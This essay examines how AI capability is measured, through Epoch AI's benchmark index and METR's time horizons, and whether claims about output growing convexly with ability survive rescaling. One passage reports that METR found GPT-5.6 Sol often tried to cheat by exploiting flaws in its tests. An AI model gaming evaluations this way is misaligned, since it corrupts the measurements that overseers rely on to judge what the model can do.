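A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it solves. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, so old and new models have often never taken the same one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the index to get around this. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

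score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic curve of item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single test item. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty therefore scores 50%.

Suppose an easy benchmark has D = 0 and α = 1, and a hard one has D = 2 and α = 2. A model that took only the easy one and scored 88% has C = 2. Another that took only the hard one and also scored 88% has C = 3. We can compare the two models even though they took different benchmarks.

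Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so a program searches for the values of C, D and α that together bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because the method needs models that link one benchmark to another.

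The scores do not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same number to every C and D, or doubling them all and halving every slope, leaves every prediction unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI's published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Changing the zero and unit is an affine rescaling, so it cannot affect whether output is convex in the index.

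Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. On the published scale, Epoch AI estimated that the best models' scores rose about 14 points a year from September 2024. In November 2026 it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. It found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that score.

### METR's time horizon

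METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. It hires professionals, mostly to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it used until mid-2026, METR had too few valid attempts and relied on an expert's figure, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. It then runs an AI model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to its successes:

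ln(P/(1 − P)) = A − B × log₂t

Here P is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. METR estimates A and B for each model. The 50% time horizon, the value of t at which P is one half, is 2^(A/B). A model with A = 4.2 and B = 0.6 has a horizon of 128 minutes. It completes 86% of 16-minute tasks and 14% of 17-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

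The time horizons of the newest models are hard to measure. METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on its old task suite. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways and trusted none of the results. The model often tried to cheat by exploiting flaws in the tests. Its estimated horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

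In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse where the work required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

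### The same progress on two axes

Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's horizons. They used about 60% of the models that had both to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, and kept the rest to check it. The relationship was close, with an R² of 0.85. In minutes, it is

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

| Model | Capability C | Horizon from the formula |
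|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

On the capability scale, the gap from GPT-4 to o1 is almost twice the gap from o1 to GPT-5. In minutes, the upper gap is about three times the lower one. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year makes the horizon grow 7.6-fold a year, so it doubles about every four months. The straight line on Epoch AI's chart and the exponential on METR's can therefore describe the same progress. (METR often draws its own chart with a logarithmic axis, which makes the exponential straight too.)

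Suppose output doubles whenever the horizon quadruples. Models with horizons of 1, 4, 16 and 64 hours then produce 1, 2, 4 and 8 units. By the formula, neighboring models are 0.38 units of capability apart, so equal steps in the index raise output by 1, 2 and 4 units, and output is convex in the index. But output is concave in the horizon, because each extra hour adds 0.33 units of output between the first two models, 0.17 between the second and third, and 0.08 between the last two.

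The slope of output against the horizon equals its slope against the index divided by the product of 3.69 and the horizon. Output is therefore convex in the horizon only if its slope against the index more than doubles each time the horizon doubles. The same data can show increasing returns to AI capability when output is plotted against the index, but diminishing returns when it is plotted against the horizon in hours.

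### What spaces the index

The index's spacing between models comes from the logistic curve that links capability to scores, which critics call the link function. Under this curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on any benchmark is the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently, as is also true of human tests.

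This choice may not matter much for the overall trend. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so the trend looks similar even without the index's intervals. As with Thurstone's plots, however, the relationship could still be quite curved at that correlation. Ranks would also be a poor replacement for the index, because if a company split one large upgrade into 100 small releases, its best model would climb 100 places instead of one.

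Ho and colleagues use a logistic curve because they suppose that a benchmark score rises roughly linearly with capability, except where the benchmark is much too easy or too hard. The logistic curve is a smooth version of that pattern. Scores also tend to follow S-shaped curves over time and as compute grows. Epoch AI accepts that other things people care about may not be linear in its index, but it treats the index as linear in capability, or at least in how impressive a model is. On this view, a steeper trend means progress has sped up.

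The straight trend is a real finding, because the method does not use release dates. But it would be evidence that the scale has equal steps only if we already knew that capability grows steadily. Whether a score is linear in capability depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers chose. If they included many tasks of nearly the same difficulty, a small improvement in a model would raise its score a lot.

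FrontierMath is a set of about 300 difficult mathematics problems. If a new model scores 50% where its predecessor scored 30%, it has solved about 60 more problems. It may be much better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one technique that those problems require. Solving half the problems also doesn't mean that a model is halfway to automating mathematics. A score like this can help rank models, but it has no natural unit for measuring the size of an improvement.

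Combining many benchmarks could average out such distortions, but only if the distortions are independent. Benchmark makers all fit their tasks to current models, and they influence one another's choice of topics. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend may therefore provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones.

### How new benchmarks can bend the trend

The mix of benchmarks also changes over time. Suppose models improve by 2 units a year at coding and by 1 unit a year at everything else. If coding makes up a fifth of an index that averages these skills, the index rises by 1.2 units a year. If new benchmarks raise coding's share to three fifths, the index rises by 1.6 units a year, even though the models are improving at the same pace as before.

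In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. One number per model cannot represent both strengths and weaknesses, so the choice of benchmarks in the index affects which model ranks higher.

Epoch AI found that progress accelerated around 2024 on three measures, including its capability index. Developers began releasing reasoning models at that time, but researchers also released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In the index, benchmarks from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, so they separate models more sharply. The fitting procedure can allow for steeper slopes only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same logistic shape.

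WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, which may mean that the newer tests caused the bend. Epoch AI points out that models take WeirdML without external tools, which recent training has not focused on, and that the benchmark had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. It also cautions that the acceleration may not extend beyond programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Either explanation fits the data, so a bend in the index does not establish that the overall pace of capability improvement changed.

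### Reading the horizon literally

Hours form a ratio scale, but if capability is proportional to the time horizon, some comparisons between models are hard to believe. METR estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 426-minute increase would then be a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

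Changing the zero or the unit does not help. The example also does not depend on one unusual release, because whenever a quantity more than doubles, the latest gain exceeds all earlier gains combined. By the same measure, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The individual figures are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doesn't take the estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 literally and gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On the 80% time horizon, the upgrade was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But better data would not remove the difficulty, which comes from treating an exponentially growing quantity as capability itself.

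Whether the result is absurd depends on what capability means. Savings that more than double in a year also grow more in that year than in all previous years combined, which isn't absurd because the saver can spend every dollar. If capability means the length of a job that people can hand over to a model, Opus 4.6 may have added more than all earlier models combined, but it is much harder to accept that it added more intelligence than all of them.

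Human working times are another reason to prefer the logarithm. On the same task, a more able person often takes some constant fraction of the time a less able one does. A problem on a doctoral exam in mathematics may take someone many thousands of times as long as one from the multiplication tables, but few would conclude that a person who can do both is thousands of times as good at mathematics as one who knows only the tables. If time grows exponentially with difficulty, exponential growth in the horizon corresponds to steady growth in the difficulty of tasks that models can complete.

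### Whose hours

The length of a task depends on who does it. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast on tasks from maintaining METR's own code as the people it hired to provide the reference times. If a new reference group were ten times as fast on every task, all horizons would be a tenth as long, but convexity would not change.

An advantage that grows with task length is a more serious problem. Suppose both groups take one minute on the shortest tasks, but the stronger group takes only 150 minutes on tasks that take the usual group 600. If the advantage grows steadily on a log scale, horizons based on the stronger group equal the usual horizons raised to the power 0.78. Output that is proportional to the usual horizon raised to the power 0.9 is then proportional to the new horizon raised to the power of about 1.15, so it changes from concave to convex.

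*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long tasks take people changes the doubling time by less than 10%. A consistent error in these times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used stronger people on harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

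Doubling the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty to curve, using results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rose roughly linearly with log time outside that range. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If output rose steadily with ability, a plot of output against log time horizon would be nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and much steeper afterwards.

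They also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After an affine rescaling, these abilities nearly coincided with METR's log horizons. METR's chart may therefore largely plot a latent trait, labelled in hours. This also makes the agreement between the two charts weaker evidence that either has the right spacing, since both rely on logistic curves fitted to successes and failures.

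### The case for task length

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) offers a practical argument for measuring AI ability in time. AI agents seem to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge for single steps, and the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. Hours are also meaningful outside the benchmark, since employers pay for labor by the hour and a customer can understand "a two-hour task" without knowing about the curve fitting behind it.

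A model's time horizon depends less on the mix of tasks than its raw score does. The share of METR's tasks that a model solves rises by about 6 percentage points with each doubling of its horizon, because the tasks are spread fairly evenly over log time. If they were spread evenly over hours, the raw score would follow the horizon itself much more closely. A well-fitted horizon would be about the same in both cases.

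A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its performance improves. If the data are edited so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on every short task it failed, its estimated horizon falls by about a quarter, because the extra successes make the fitted curve steeper and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. An improvement can therefore even lower a model's place in the ranking.

A horizon also applies only to a particular kind of work. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer visually than for software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that horizons at 80% success extrapolated from Epoch AI's index were 33 times as long as the figure for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the figure for Google. A constant factor would not affect convexity, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. If so, output could be concave in the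 benchmark horizon and convex in the horizon for real work.

METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. A model that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that take more work to fix. METR also thinks there is a good argument that an AI system with fully general abilities would have an infinite horizon. If a system could reach that point at a finite index value, the straight line relating the index to log horizon would have to bend upward before that value.

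### Money

Even if AI capability has no true unit, people can still ask what it is worth. Some critics of both charts consider money the least bad measure, because it measures something people already care about. The amount a customer would pay for an upgrade measures its value to that customer, though it may not show how much more capable the new model is. Likewise, it is easier to know whether to worry about a doubling of unemployment than about an index of 300.

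A model's capability is only loosely related to the money it earns. Companies may adopt a model long after it becomes good enough, and investors may subsidize its price. While time horizons grew from about one hour to five in 2025 and early 2026, the effect of AI on programmers' speed in METR's studies went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speed-up of about 20%, with many caveats. Prices also depend on competition, so an upgrade can lose much of its market value when a competitor releases an equally good model.

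A task's monetary value also does not reliably indicate how hard it is for AI. METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a task's value and a model's success rate in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs.

Money is more useful here as a measure of output than as a scale for capability. If capability were anchored to revenue, revenue would be a straight line in capability by definition, as earnings are when test scores are anchored to them. A buyer can avoid choosing a capability scale by comparing the models' values directly. If three successive models are worth $20, $40 and $100 a month to a company, the second upgrade is worth three times as much as the first, however far apart the models are on the index or in time horizon.

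## What can be said on every scale

Many claims about ability and output are scale-free, meaning that no monotone rescaling of ability can change whether they are true. For example, a buyer can compare AI models by what they are worth without a scale of ability. A scale-free claim can refer to people's order by ability and to their output in its own units, but not to the distance between two levels of ability.

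### Levels, ratios and costs

Suppose four people, from least to most able, write 2, 2, 3 and 15 papers. Output is flat between the first two people and rises after that. This is true whether we label their abilities 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 1, 10, 11 and 500. The finding that performance in colleges and workplaces keeps rising with ability holds on every scale for the same reason.

A jump in output also remains a jump when ability is rescaled. If output never falls as ability rises, and jumps by 10 papers at some level, everyone above that level writes at least 10 more papers than everyone below it. In a large population, a steep but smooth curve has no such level, because people just above and just below any point write almost the same number of papers.

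Ratios of output between particular people or groups don't depend on the scale either. In Terviö's data, men with the highest score on one subtest were more than seven times as likely to be inventors as men below the median, and spacing the scores differently would not change that ratio. A different test could change it by putting other men at the top.

Some claims sound like convexity but don't depend on the scale of ability. One example is that going from the 90th to the 99th percentile of ability adds more output than going from the 50th to the 90th. Changing the scale doesn't change anyone's percentile, so this claim is either true on every scale or false on every scale. But even if true, it doesn't show that output is convex in ability, because the 90th and 99th percentiles may also be further apart in ability than the 50th and 90th.

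The number of median workers needed to replace one top worker does not depend on the scale of ability, but it need not equal the ratio of their outputs. Suppose a top mathematician has a 50% chance of solving a problem and a median one has a 1% chance. The ratio of their chances is 50. If median mathematicians work independently, and someone can recognize a correct solution, it takes 69 of them to reach a 50% chance that at least one succeeds. If a median mathematician has no chance, no number of them is enough.

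We can also plot output against the cost of ability. Suppose programmers who charge $50, $100 and $150 an hour fix 1, 3 and 6 bugs an hour. The first extra $50 buys two more fixes and the second buys three more, so output is convex in price. Changing the scale used for the programmers' ability doesn't affect this, just as it didn't affect the comparison of patents with schooling. The curve of output against training compute is another example. Such curves can change when prices or methods change, but a buyer can use them to see what the next dollar adds.

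### Why complementarity survives

Ability often matters more in combination with other inputs, such as good equipment or able colleagues. Here, two inputs are complements if having more of one increases the gain from having more of the other. Suppose a new microscope raises a weaker scientist's output from 2 papers to 3 and a stronger scientist's from 4 to 8. The microscope adds 1 paper for the weaker scientist and 4 for the stronger one, so it complements ability. This comparison depends only on the paper counts and which scientist is stronger, so rescaling the ability scores doesn't change it.

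The general proof is short. Let output be F(x, k), where x is ability and k is the other input. They are complements where the cross-derivative ∂²F/∂x∂k is positive. Now give each ability level x a new label w, with x = g(w), where g is smooth and its slope g′ is positive. Output in terms of the new label is G(w, k) = F(g(w), k), and the chain rule gives

∂²G/∂w∂k = g′(w) × ∂²F/∂x∂k

Because g′(w) is positive, the cross-derivative keeps its sign. If we relabel the other input too, with k = h(v), the cross-derivative is also multiplied by h′(v), which is positive. Relabeling can therefore change the size of the cross-derivative, but not whether the inputs are complements.

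Convexity lacks this protection. The second derivative with respect to ability alone is

∂²G/∂w² = g′(w)² × ∂²F/∂x² + g″(w) × ∂F/∂x

The first term keeps its sign. When output rises with ability, the second term has the same sign as g″(w), and a suitable choice of g can make it positive or negative and large enough to outweigh the first.

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, gives a well-known example of complementarity. The O-ring was the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, making a product takes several tasks, and a mistake in any of them can ruin it. If worker i does their task correctly with probability qᵢ, and a faultless product is worth B, the average value of output for a given amount of capital is

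y = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

With two tasks, the cross-derivative of output with respect to the workers' skills is B if we measure skill by q, and B × q₁(1 − q₁) × q₂(1 − q₂) if we measure it in logits. Both are positive. But the shape of output in one worker's own skill changes with the scale, from a straight line in q to an S-shaped curve in logits.

The sign of the cross-derivative determines which way of pairing workers produces more. Suppose two workers have q = 0.9, two have q = 0.6, and a faultless product is worth $100,000. Two firms that each pair a strong worker with a weak one produce $54,000 each, or $108,000 in total. If the strong workers join one firm and the weak workers the other, the firms produce $81,000 and $36,000, or $117,000 in total. Kremer shows that a competitive market sorts workers in this second way, and this prediction holds on every scale of skill. He also concludes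 that wages and output rise steeply with skill, but the shape of that rise depends on measuring skill by q.

The cross-derivative is negative for other kinds of work. If two people attempt the same problem independently and only one needs to succeed, the chance of success is q₁ + q₂ − q₁q₂, and the cross-derivative is −1. Each person is a backup for the other, so a strong partner adds less to a strong worker than to a weak one. With the same four workers, two mixed pairs solve an average of 1.92 out of two problems, compared with 1.83 for two sorted pairs.

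In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Garett Jones models a related contrast between O-ring jobs, where workers' skills are strong complements, and "foolproof" jobs, where two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. The number of workers needed to replace an excellent one therefore depends on the job as well as the person. Jones uses this contrast to explain why differences in skill go with modest wage differences within a country but huge productivity differences between countries.

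### When the outcome has no natural units

The proof requires output to stay in its original units. If we take the logarithm of output in the O-ring model, we get ln y = ln B + ln q₁ + ln q₂, whose cross-derivative is zero because a better colleague raises a strong worker's output and a weak worker's output by the same percentage. Firms can ignore this when they hire, because they earn dollars. But psychologists often use an outcome as a proxy for something they can't observe, and then they have no obvious reason to prefer one scale for the outcome over another.

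*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes this problem in memory research. Psychologists say that two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Loftus imagines an experiment in which people try to recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, under two learning conditions. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall after 5 seconds | 90% | 60% |
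| Recall after 20 seconds | 80% | 40% |
| Loss in percentage points | 10 | 20 |
| Loss in log-odds of recall | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Loss in odds of recall | 5 | 0.83 |

People seem to forget faster in condition 2 if we measure recall in percentage points, equally fast in both conditions if we use log-odds, and faster in condition 1 if we use odds. Psychologists call such an interaction removable. Loftus argues that we can't tell from an experiment like this which condition causes faster forgetting unless we have a theory of how recall depends on the information stored in memory.

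Rescaling cannot remove an interaction in which the conditions reverse order. If recall fell from 90% after 5 seconds to 40% after 20 in condition 1, and from 80% to 60% in condition 2, condition 1 would be better after 5 seconds and worse after 20 on any increasing scale of memory.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100 km trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h. They also surveyed students, faculty, textbooks and journal articles, and found that experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of removable interactions 33 years after Loftus's paper.

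For the same reason, the claim that good teaching helps able pupils more is secure if the outcome is years of schooling, but not if it is a test score used as a measure of knowledge. Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* includes scores with a floor or ceiling among the cases where such interactions can appear or disappear.

### Comparing groups by order alone

Researchers can also compare groups using only the order of scores. *Metric-Free Measures of Test Score Trends and Gaps with Policy-Relevant Examples* (Ho and Haertel, 2006) develops measures that stay the same under any rescaling that preserves this order. One is the probability P that a random member of one group outscores a random member of another. Suppose one group scores 50, 60 and 80 and another scores 55, 70 and 90. The member of the second group scores higher in 6 of the 9 possible pairs, so P is 0.67. Squaring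 every score doesn't change who scores higher in any pair, so P stays the same.

They also convert P into something like a gap in standard deviations:

V = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P)

Here V is 0.61. If some rescaling turns both groups' scores into bell curves, V is the gap between their averages on that scale, divided by a typical standard deviation of the two groups. V is the same on every scale of ability, but the spacing between its values again comes from the bell curve, so a V of 0.6 doesn't show a gap in ability twice as large as a V of 0.3 does.

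More familiar measures are less stable. Ho and Reardon (2012), in *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*, note that plausible rescalings can change the usual gap between averages by more than 0.10 standard deviations. Pass rates depend on where officials set the passing score. Ho (2007), in *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests*, found that Arizona's pass rate on a US national reading test for fourth graders rose by 1 percentage point or fell by 2 between 2003 and 2005, depending on which of the test's three official cut scores he used as the passing score. Using measures that depend only on the order of scores, he found that states' own tests showed significantly more improvement than the national test.

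Sometimes even a comparison of averages comes out the same way on every scale. If, for every score c, a larger share of group A than of group B scores above c, then group A has the higher average under every increasing rescaling. A rescaling that gives 1 point to everyone above c and 0 to everyone else makes a group's average equal to its share above c. We can build any increasing rescaling out of such steps, and group A is ahead on each of them. But if group B has the larger share above even one score, a rescaling with a big enough step there puts group B ahead.

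Nielsen's finding that the reading gap between rich and poor households narrowed between 1980 and 1997 relies on this condition. The whole distribution of reading scores moved up for young people from poor households and down for those from rich ones, so the gap narrowed on any scale that gives higher scores more value. In mathematics, the more able students from poor households improved while the least able fell behind, and the scores of students from rich households fell, so whether the gap narrowed depends on how much weight low scores get. The method gives the direction of a change but not its size.

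Many comparisons fail the condition, but that doesn't make every scale equally plausible. Nielsen points out that a student with an SAT score of 1500 is probably closer in achievement to one with 1510 than to one with 1000, even if the ratio of the true distances isn't exactly 1 to 50. He therefore asks how far the true scale would have to differ from the published one to reverse a result. The scales would have to differ by at least 2 standard deviations at some point to reverse the reading gap between Black and white students in one survey, but a difference of 0.15 standard deviations was enough to reverse the change over time in the reading gap between rich and poor students in another. One could test a claim of convexity the same way, with output in place of the gap.

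### When fixing a scale is harmless

Economists who study how children's skills develop have to give skill a unit, because they never observe it directly. They usually call this a normalization, which suggests that the choice makes no difference. Freyberger (2020), in *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models*, gives a definition that lets them check. Let M be the set of all parameter values that fit the data equally well, let N be the values that the chosen convention allows, and let g be the quantity of interest, such as the effect of tutoring on earnings. The convention is a normalization with respect to g if

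{g(m) : m in both M and N} = {g(m) : m in M}

A convention is harmless if adopting it excludes no answer that the data allowed. The spacing of IQ scores passes this test for the claim that one person produces ten times as much as another, but not for the claim that output is convex in ability, because other spacings fit the same data and give a different answer.

In one of Freyberger's examples, a child's skill depends equally on earlier skill and on what parents invest, apart from random shocks:

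ln(next skill) = ½ × ln(skill) + ½ × ln(investment)

Investing 1% more raises the next period's skill by 0.5% at every age. Researchers observe a noisy measure of log skill. Suppose someone records this measure in months instead of years, which multiplies it by 12. An economist then uses the first measurement to set the unit of log skill and assumes, as is common, that the two coefficients add up to 1 in every period.

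Initial log skill is now 12 times as large, so its coefficient shrinks from 1/2 to 1/24. The coefficient of investment is still 1/2, so the two add up to 13/24. To bring the total to 1, the next period's log skill has to be multiplied by 24/13, which makes the coefficients 1/13 and 12/13. Investing 1% more in the first period therefore seems to raise skill by 0.923%. The same adjustment has less effect in each later period, and by the fifth the estimate is 0.515%. Early investment now seems far more valuable than later investment, although the two versions of the model fit the data equally well.

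Converting years to months is only an affine rescaling, but it can invalidate the assumption that the coefficients add up to 1.

Changing the unit of skill can also change policy advice. In a second example, a government gives families extra income and wants to divide it between two periods of childhood to maximize average final skill. The best share for the first period is about 31%. Multiplying the skill measures by a quarter changes the recommendation to 45%, and multiplying them by four changes it to 0%. Freyberger recommends asking instead how investment affects a child's later rank in skill, or an adult outcome such as earnings, because those answers don't depend on the unit of skill.

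### Rewriting the argument about AI

The argument that a slightly smarter AI system would be far more powerful than any human often relies on convexity:

1. Output is convex in ability.
2. An AI system is slightly more able than the best human.
3. It would therefore produce far more than the best human.

The conclusion does not follow, even on a scale with equal steps. Suppose the median researcher produces 1 unit and the best produces 10, and the AI system's lead in ability over the best researcher is a tenth of the best researcher's lead over the median. If output is convex all the way up to the AI system, the curve above the best researcher is at least as steep as its average slope between the median and the best. The system then produces at least 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 10.9 units, so convexity guarantees only a 9% advantage over the best researcher. Evidence about people can't show that the curve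 remains convex above them.

A better version replaces convexity with ratios of output:

1. In a profession of 2 million people, the best person produces 10 times as much as the 1,000th-best.
2. An AI system is a millionfold in rank above the best person, so it matches the best person from a million Earths.
3. Above the human range, each further step in ability multiplies output by the same factor as it does between the 1,000th-best person and the best.
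4. The system therefore produces many times as much as the best person.

The first premise does not depend on the scale of ability. The second states the size of the lead in a unit that depends only on how people rank, although most of the people in the ranking are imaginary. If we stated the lead in IQ points or logits instead, the second premise would need a scale as well.

The third premise needs a scale because it refers to equal steps. In tenfold steps of rank, the best person is three steps above the 1,000th-best, and the AI system is six steps above the best person. If every three steps multiply output by 10, the system produces 100 times as much as the best person. In standard deviations, the two gaps are about 1.6 and 2.2, so the system produces only about 25 times as much. Both calculations use the same people, the same outputs and the same rank for the AI system. For a system that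 already exists, we can avoid the second and third premises by counting what it produces.

The earlier chess argument uses only win rates, so it doesn't depend on the ability scale having equal steps. An AI system that wins 60% of independent games against the best human has about a 98% chance of winning a majority of 101 games. But the argument applies to repeated contests, not to output in general.

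Benjamin Jones's model of research replaces the third premise with assumptions about tasks. Its measure of intelligence is machine productivity, which is already on a ratio scale. A 1% rise in productivity raises the pace of research by s%, where s is the machines' share of research spending. This share can't exceed 1, and it falls as machines improve. If it starts at one third and bottlenecks are fairly strong (θ = −1), even infinitely productive machines make research only 2.25 times as fast.

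If the machines also took over 90% of the tasks that people now do, the limit would be 225 times. These limits do not depend on the scale, because measuring machine intelligence differently does not change the fastest pace it can produce. In the model, an improvement in machines also adds more to the pace when machines do more of the tasks, and this complementarity holds on every scale.

Jones also compares how much output a dollar buys from a machine and from a person. Suppose an AI system replaces people at every research task and is 10% more productive at each one. If the system costs as much as a person, research becomes 10% faster for the same budget. If it costs a hundredth as much and prices stay fixed, research becomes 110 times as fast. An AI system only slightly more able than people could therefore greatly speed up research if it were cheap enough and could do all the tasks, whether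 or not output is convex in ability.
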